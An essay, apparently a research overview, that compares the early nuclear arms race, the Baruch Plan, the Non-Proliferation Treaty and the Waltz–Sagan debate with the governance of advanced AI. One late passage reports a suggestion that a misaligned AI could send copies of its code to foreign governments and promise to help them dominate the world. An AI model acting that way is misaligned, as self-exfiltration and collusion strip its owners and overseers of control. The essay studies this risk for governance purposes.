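American intelligence analysts expected the Soviet Union to take much longer to build a bomb than it did. In October 1946, they predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and by July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date. The memo that gave President Truman this estimate, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, added that the Soviet leadership had been "seriously disturbed by the lack of progress" in 1947. The analysts repeated the 1953 date five days before the Soviet test. According to Burr (2009), they did so again three weeks after the test because they had not heard about it.

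Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces much of the error to uranium. The United States and Britain controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, and export controls kept related equipment from the Soviet Union. The analysts thought this would hold the Soviets back. Then an informant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that a chemical plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when total American production was 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much was extracting uranium metal. The analysts gave the report little weight because they believed the Soviets lacked the ore for such a large programme. But the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence knew nothing about. Somebody who judges a Chinese AI developer by its known stock of chips could make the same mistake.

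Burr estimates that spies inside the American project saved the Soviets "a year or two", so the American lead might otherwise have been five or six years. The Soviets also had help from German scientists they had captured and from an official American report on the bomb project, and they knew for certain that a bomb would work. They still had to build the mines, reactors and factories themselves. One historian cited by Zaidi and Dafoe estimates that this cost more than the American programme.

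*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Toby Ord argues that even a project as secretive as the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos would leak its main ideas. Its rivals would stay close behind, so a developer should not leave safety work until just before it builds powerful AI.

The next lead was shorter, though how much shorter depends on what counts as catching up. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon nine months later, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* notes, but it was a much weaker design. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb like the American one in November 1955, three years after the American test.

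### Why the United States did not strike first

Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell did too, according to someone who heard him speak. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States did not attack. It had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 a year later, and its planners did not know where many of the targets were. An attack would probably have started a general war in which the Soviet army occupied much of Europe for at least a year and millions of people died. The American public was tired of war, and many officials thought that diplomacy could contain the Soviet Union.

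The United States had a four-year monopoly on the most destructive weapon in the world, and it did not gain a decisive strategic advantage. This is good evidence that the first developer of AGI would not automatically dominate everyone else. The evidence is weaker if AGI can improve itself quickly, because bombs took years to accumulate, while the owner of an AGI could immediately run as many copies as its chips allowed.

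The United States also held back partly because officials wrongly thought they had until 1953 and so felt little urgency. Zaidi and Dafoe think a strike would have been a more realistic option if officials had known how far the Soviets had got and where their facilities were. Rendall and colleagues expect disbelief to have a similar effect with AI, since leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so an attack by either on the other's data centres would be far more dangerous than an attack on the Soviet Union would have been in 1947. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

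### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed giving a United Nations authority ownership of all uranium and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no single country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Baruch told the UN that June that it had "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). His version promised violators swift punishment that no Security Council member could veto. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. The Americans could therefore have learned the Soviets' secrets and then withdrawn.

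The Soviet counterproposal put disarmament first. All countries would destroy their bombs within three months, the veto would remain, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. Neither side would accept the other's plan. Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan in December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better drafting would have helped the Baruch Plan. Stalin had already committed himself to building a bomb, and any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it what to attack. They think success would have required a very different world, such as one where the United States and the Soviet Union were equally strong. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, was founded in 1957. The forum post *you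 need to know about the baruch plan* calls it much weaker than the authority in the original proposals.

According to Rendall and colleagues, some researchers now propose an international monopoly on advanced AI along the same lines. Such a plan could easily meet the same objection Stalin had, for example if China had to open its data centres to inspectors at once while American companies kept their best models until the last stage. A RAND study in Hatz's review concludes that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. This makes it harder for a leader to use its lead to negotiate a safe agreement, because the longer the lead, the more its rivals would have to take on trust.

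### From two holders to nine

Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25. By the end of the 1970s there were six, including Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb, or seven counting India, which had tested a device but had not yet built an arsenal. Pakistan and North Korea came later. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

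The shortage of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes, explains part of the difference. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the kind a bomb needs, and separating it takes a large industrial plant. Making plutonium takes a reactor and a plant to process the spent fuel. Most countries could not build these quickly or hide them easily.

Alliances reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could have built them but relied on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes. Britain and France, however, built their own despite being American allies.

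Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers the treaty one of the clearest models for governing AI, because it combines legal commitments with independent checks by the IAEA. Those checks missed Iraq's secret programme in the 1980s. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left before testing a bomb. Nearly every other country has kept its promise, but many of them might not have wanted a bomb anyway, so nobody can say how much the treaty contributed.

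According to the RAND study, this treaty succeeded where Baruch's plan had failed because, by the 1960s, the two superpowers could destroy each other and both benefited from keeping other countries from getting the bomb. The Institute for Security Studies' *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* concludes from this history that the United States and China need to be roughly equal in AI before they can govern it together. It adds that the only country to use the bomb did so while no other country had one. However, the United States used it at the end of a world war and did not use it again in the remaining four years of its monopoly. Deterrence did not require equality either, since the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis. The history fits Davidson's view that two AI projects may be better than either one or six, but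 it is a single case.

### Whether more holders made the world safer

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that, with nuclear weapons, "more may be better". A country that attacks a weaker neighbour with ordinary forces can hope to win with bearable losses, but not if even a few surviving warheads could destroy the attacker's cities. Waltz therefore expected nuclear weapons to make every government cautious, and a small arsenal to be enough to deter a country with a large one. He preferred gradual spread to either no spread or rapid spread, so his argument gives little support to letting a dangerous AI capability pass from one company to thousands of people within months.

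Scott Sagan, another political scientist, answered that governments may be cautious, but military organisations handle the weapons. These organisations follow fixed routines, protect their own interests and sometimes hide their failures. Each new nuclear power adds another organisation that can have an accident or misread a warning. Sagan also thought military officers were more likely than civilians to favour preventive war, as American generals did in the late 1940s.

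Two incidents show how close a nuclear accident can come. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had set off the satellites' sensors.

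The first incident supports Sagan because it involved no enemy and no bad decision by a government. Waltz could reply that a country with ten bombs has less reason to keep them in the air. The second supports Sagan's view that machines are unreliable, although Petrov's hesitation is the kind of caution Waltz expected.

The evidence from wars is mixed too. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, which supports Waltz's view. But Burr reports that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested weapons, though deterrence may have kept that war small.

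No nuclear weapon has exploded in war or by accident since 1945, although nine countries have held them for a combined total of roughly 500 years. This record rules out a very high yearly risk, but not one that is dangerous in the long run, so it is weaker evidence for Waltz than it may seem. If each country had an independent 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing such an explosion, there would have been a 61 per cent chance of none so far, but there would still be a 36 per cent chance of at least one over the next fifty years. Rendall and colleagues think that decades without nuclear war have made governments complacent, and fear that early success in aligning AI could do the same.

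### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Unlike nuclear weapons, AI models can be copied, and this difference most affects how many actors hold them. Soviet spies saved their country only a year or two of work on the bomb, whereas whoever steals model weights gets a finished system. Hatz cites researchers who say that releasing model weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent of fissile material, since few companies can make them and an AI developer needs many. Some researchers in Hatz's review think that inspectors could verify an AI treaty by tracking chips. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and ordinary businesses use them everywhere. Governments would also have to keep tightening any limit on chips, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given AI capability, whereas a bomb will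 always need kilograms of fissile material.

Deterrence depends on knowing whom to punish. A missile's launch site is usually obvious, but the source of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may not be. Even a secret nuclear test leaves evidence. An American weather plane picked up radioactive traces five days after the Soviet test of 1949. Training an AI model leaves no comparable trace, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

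Unlike a bomb, an AI system can also have goals, and a misaligned one might act against its owner. It might even increase the number of holders itself. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion that such a system could send copies of its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. Waltz's argument does not cover this case because it assumes that owners decide what their weapons do. Sagan's argument applies more easily because it assumes only that organisations are fallible. An accident with a misaligned system could also spread far beyond where it began.

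Governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, but private companies lead in AI. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Companies have no cities that others could threaten to strike in retaliation for an attack, and they make money by giving customers access to what they build. But a government can regulate a company on its own territory without negotiating a treaty.

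The value of a nuclear lead also levels off. Once a country can survive an attack and still destroy its enemy, thousands of extra warheads add little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further progress in AI would stop bringing an advantage. If there is none, a country behind in AI could not feel safe as China did for decades with a few hundred warheads, and would have a stronger reason to keep racing.

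Critics have used differences like these to argue that the comparison is useless. Hatz disagrees, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Most of the studies in the review that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress the limits of using the IAEA as a model, and several propose combining features of different institutions instead. One proposal, "NPT+", would let a limited number of countries have advanced AI while sharing its benefits with the rest. Those benefits would need to be much larger than the original treaty's, because Japan and West Germany grew rich without nuclear weapons, but a country that gave up advanced AI might also give up much of its future prosperity.
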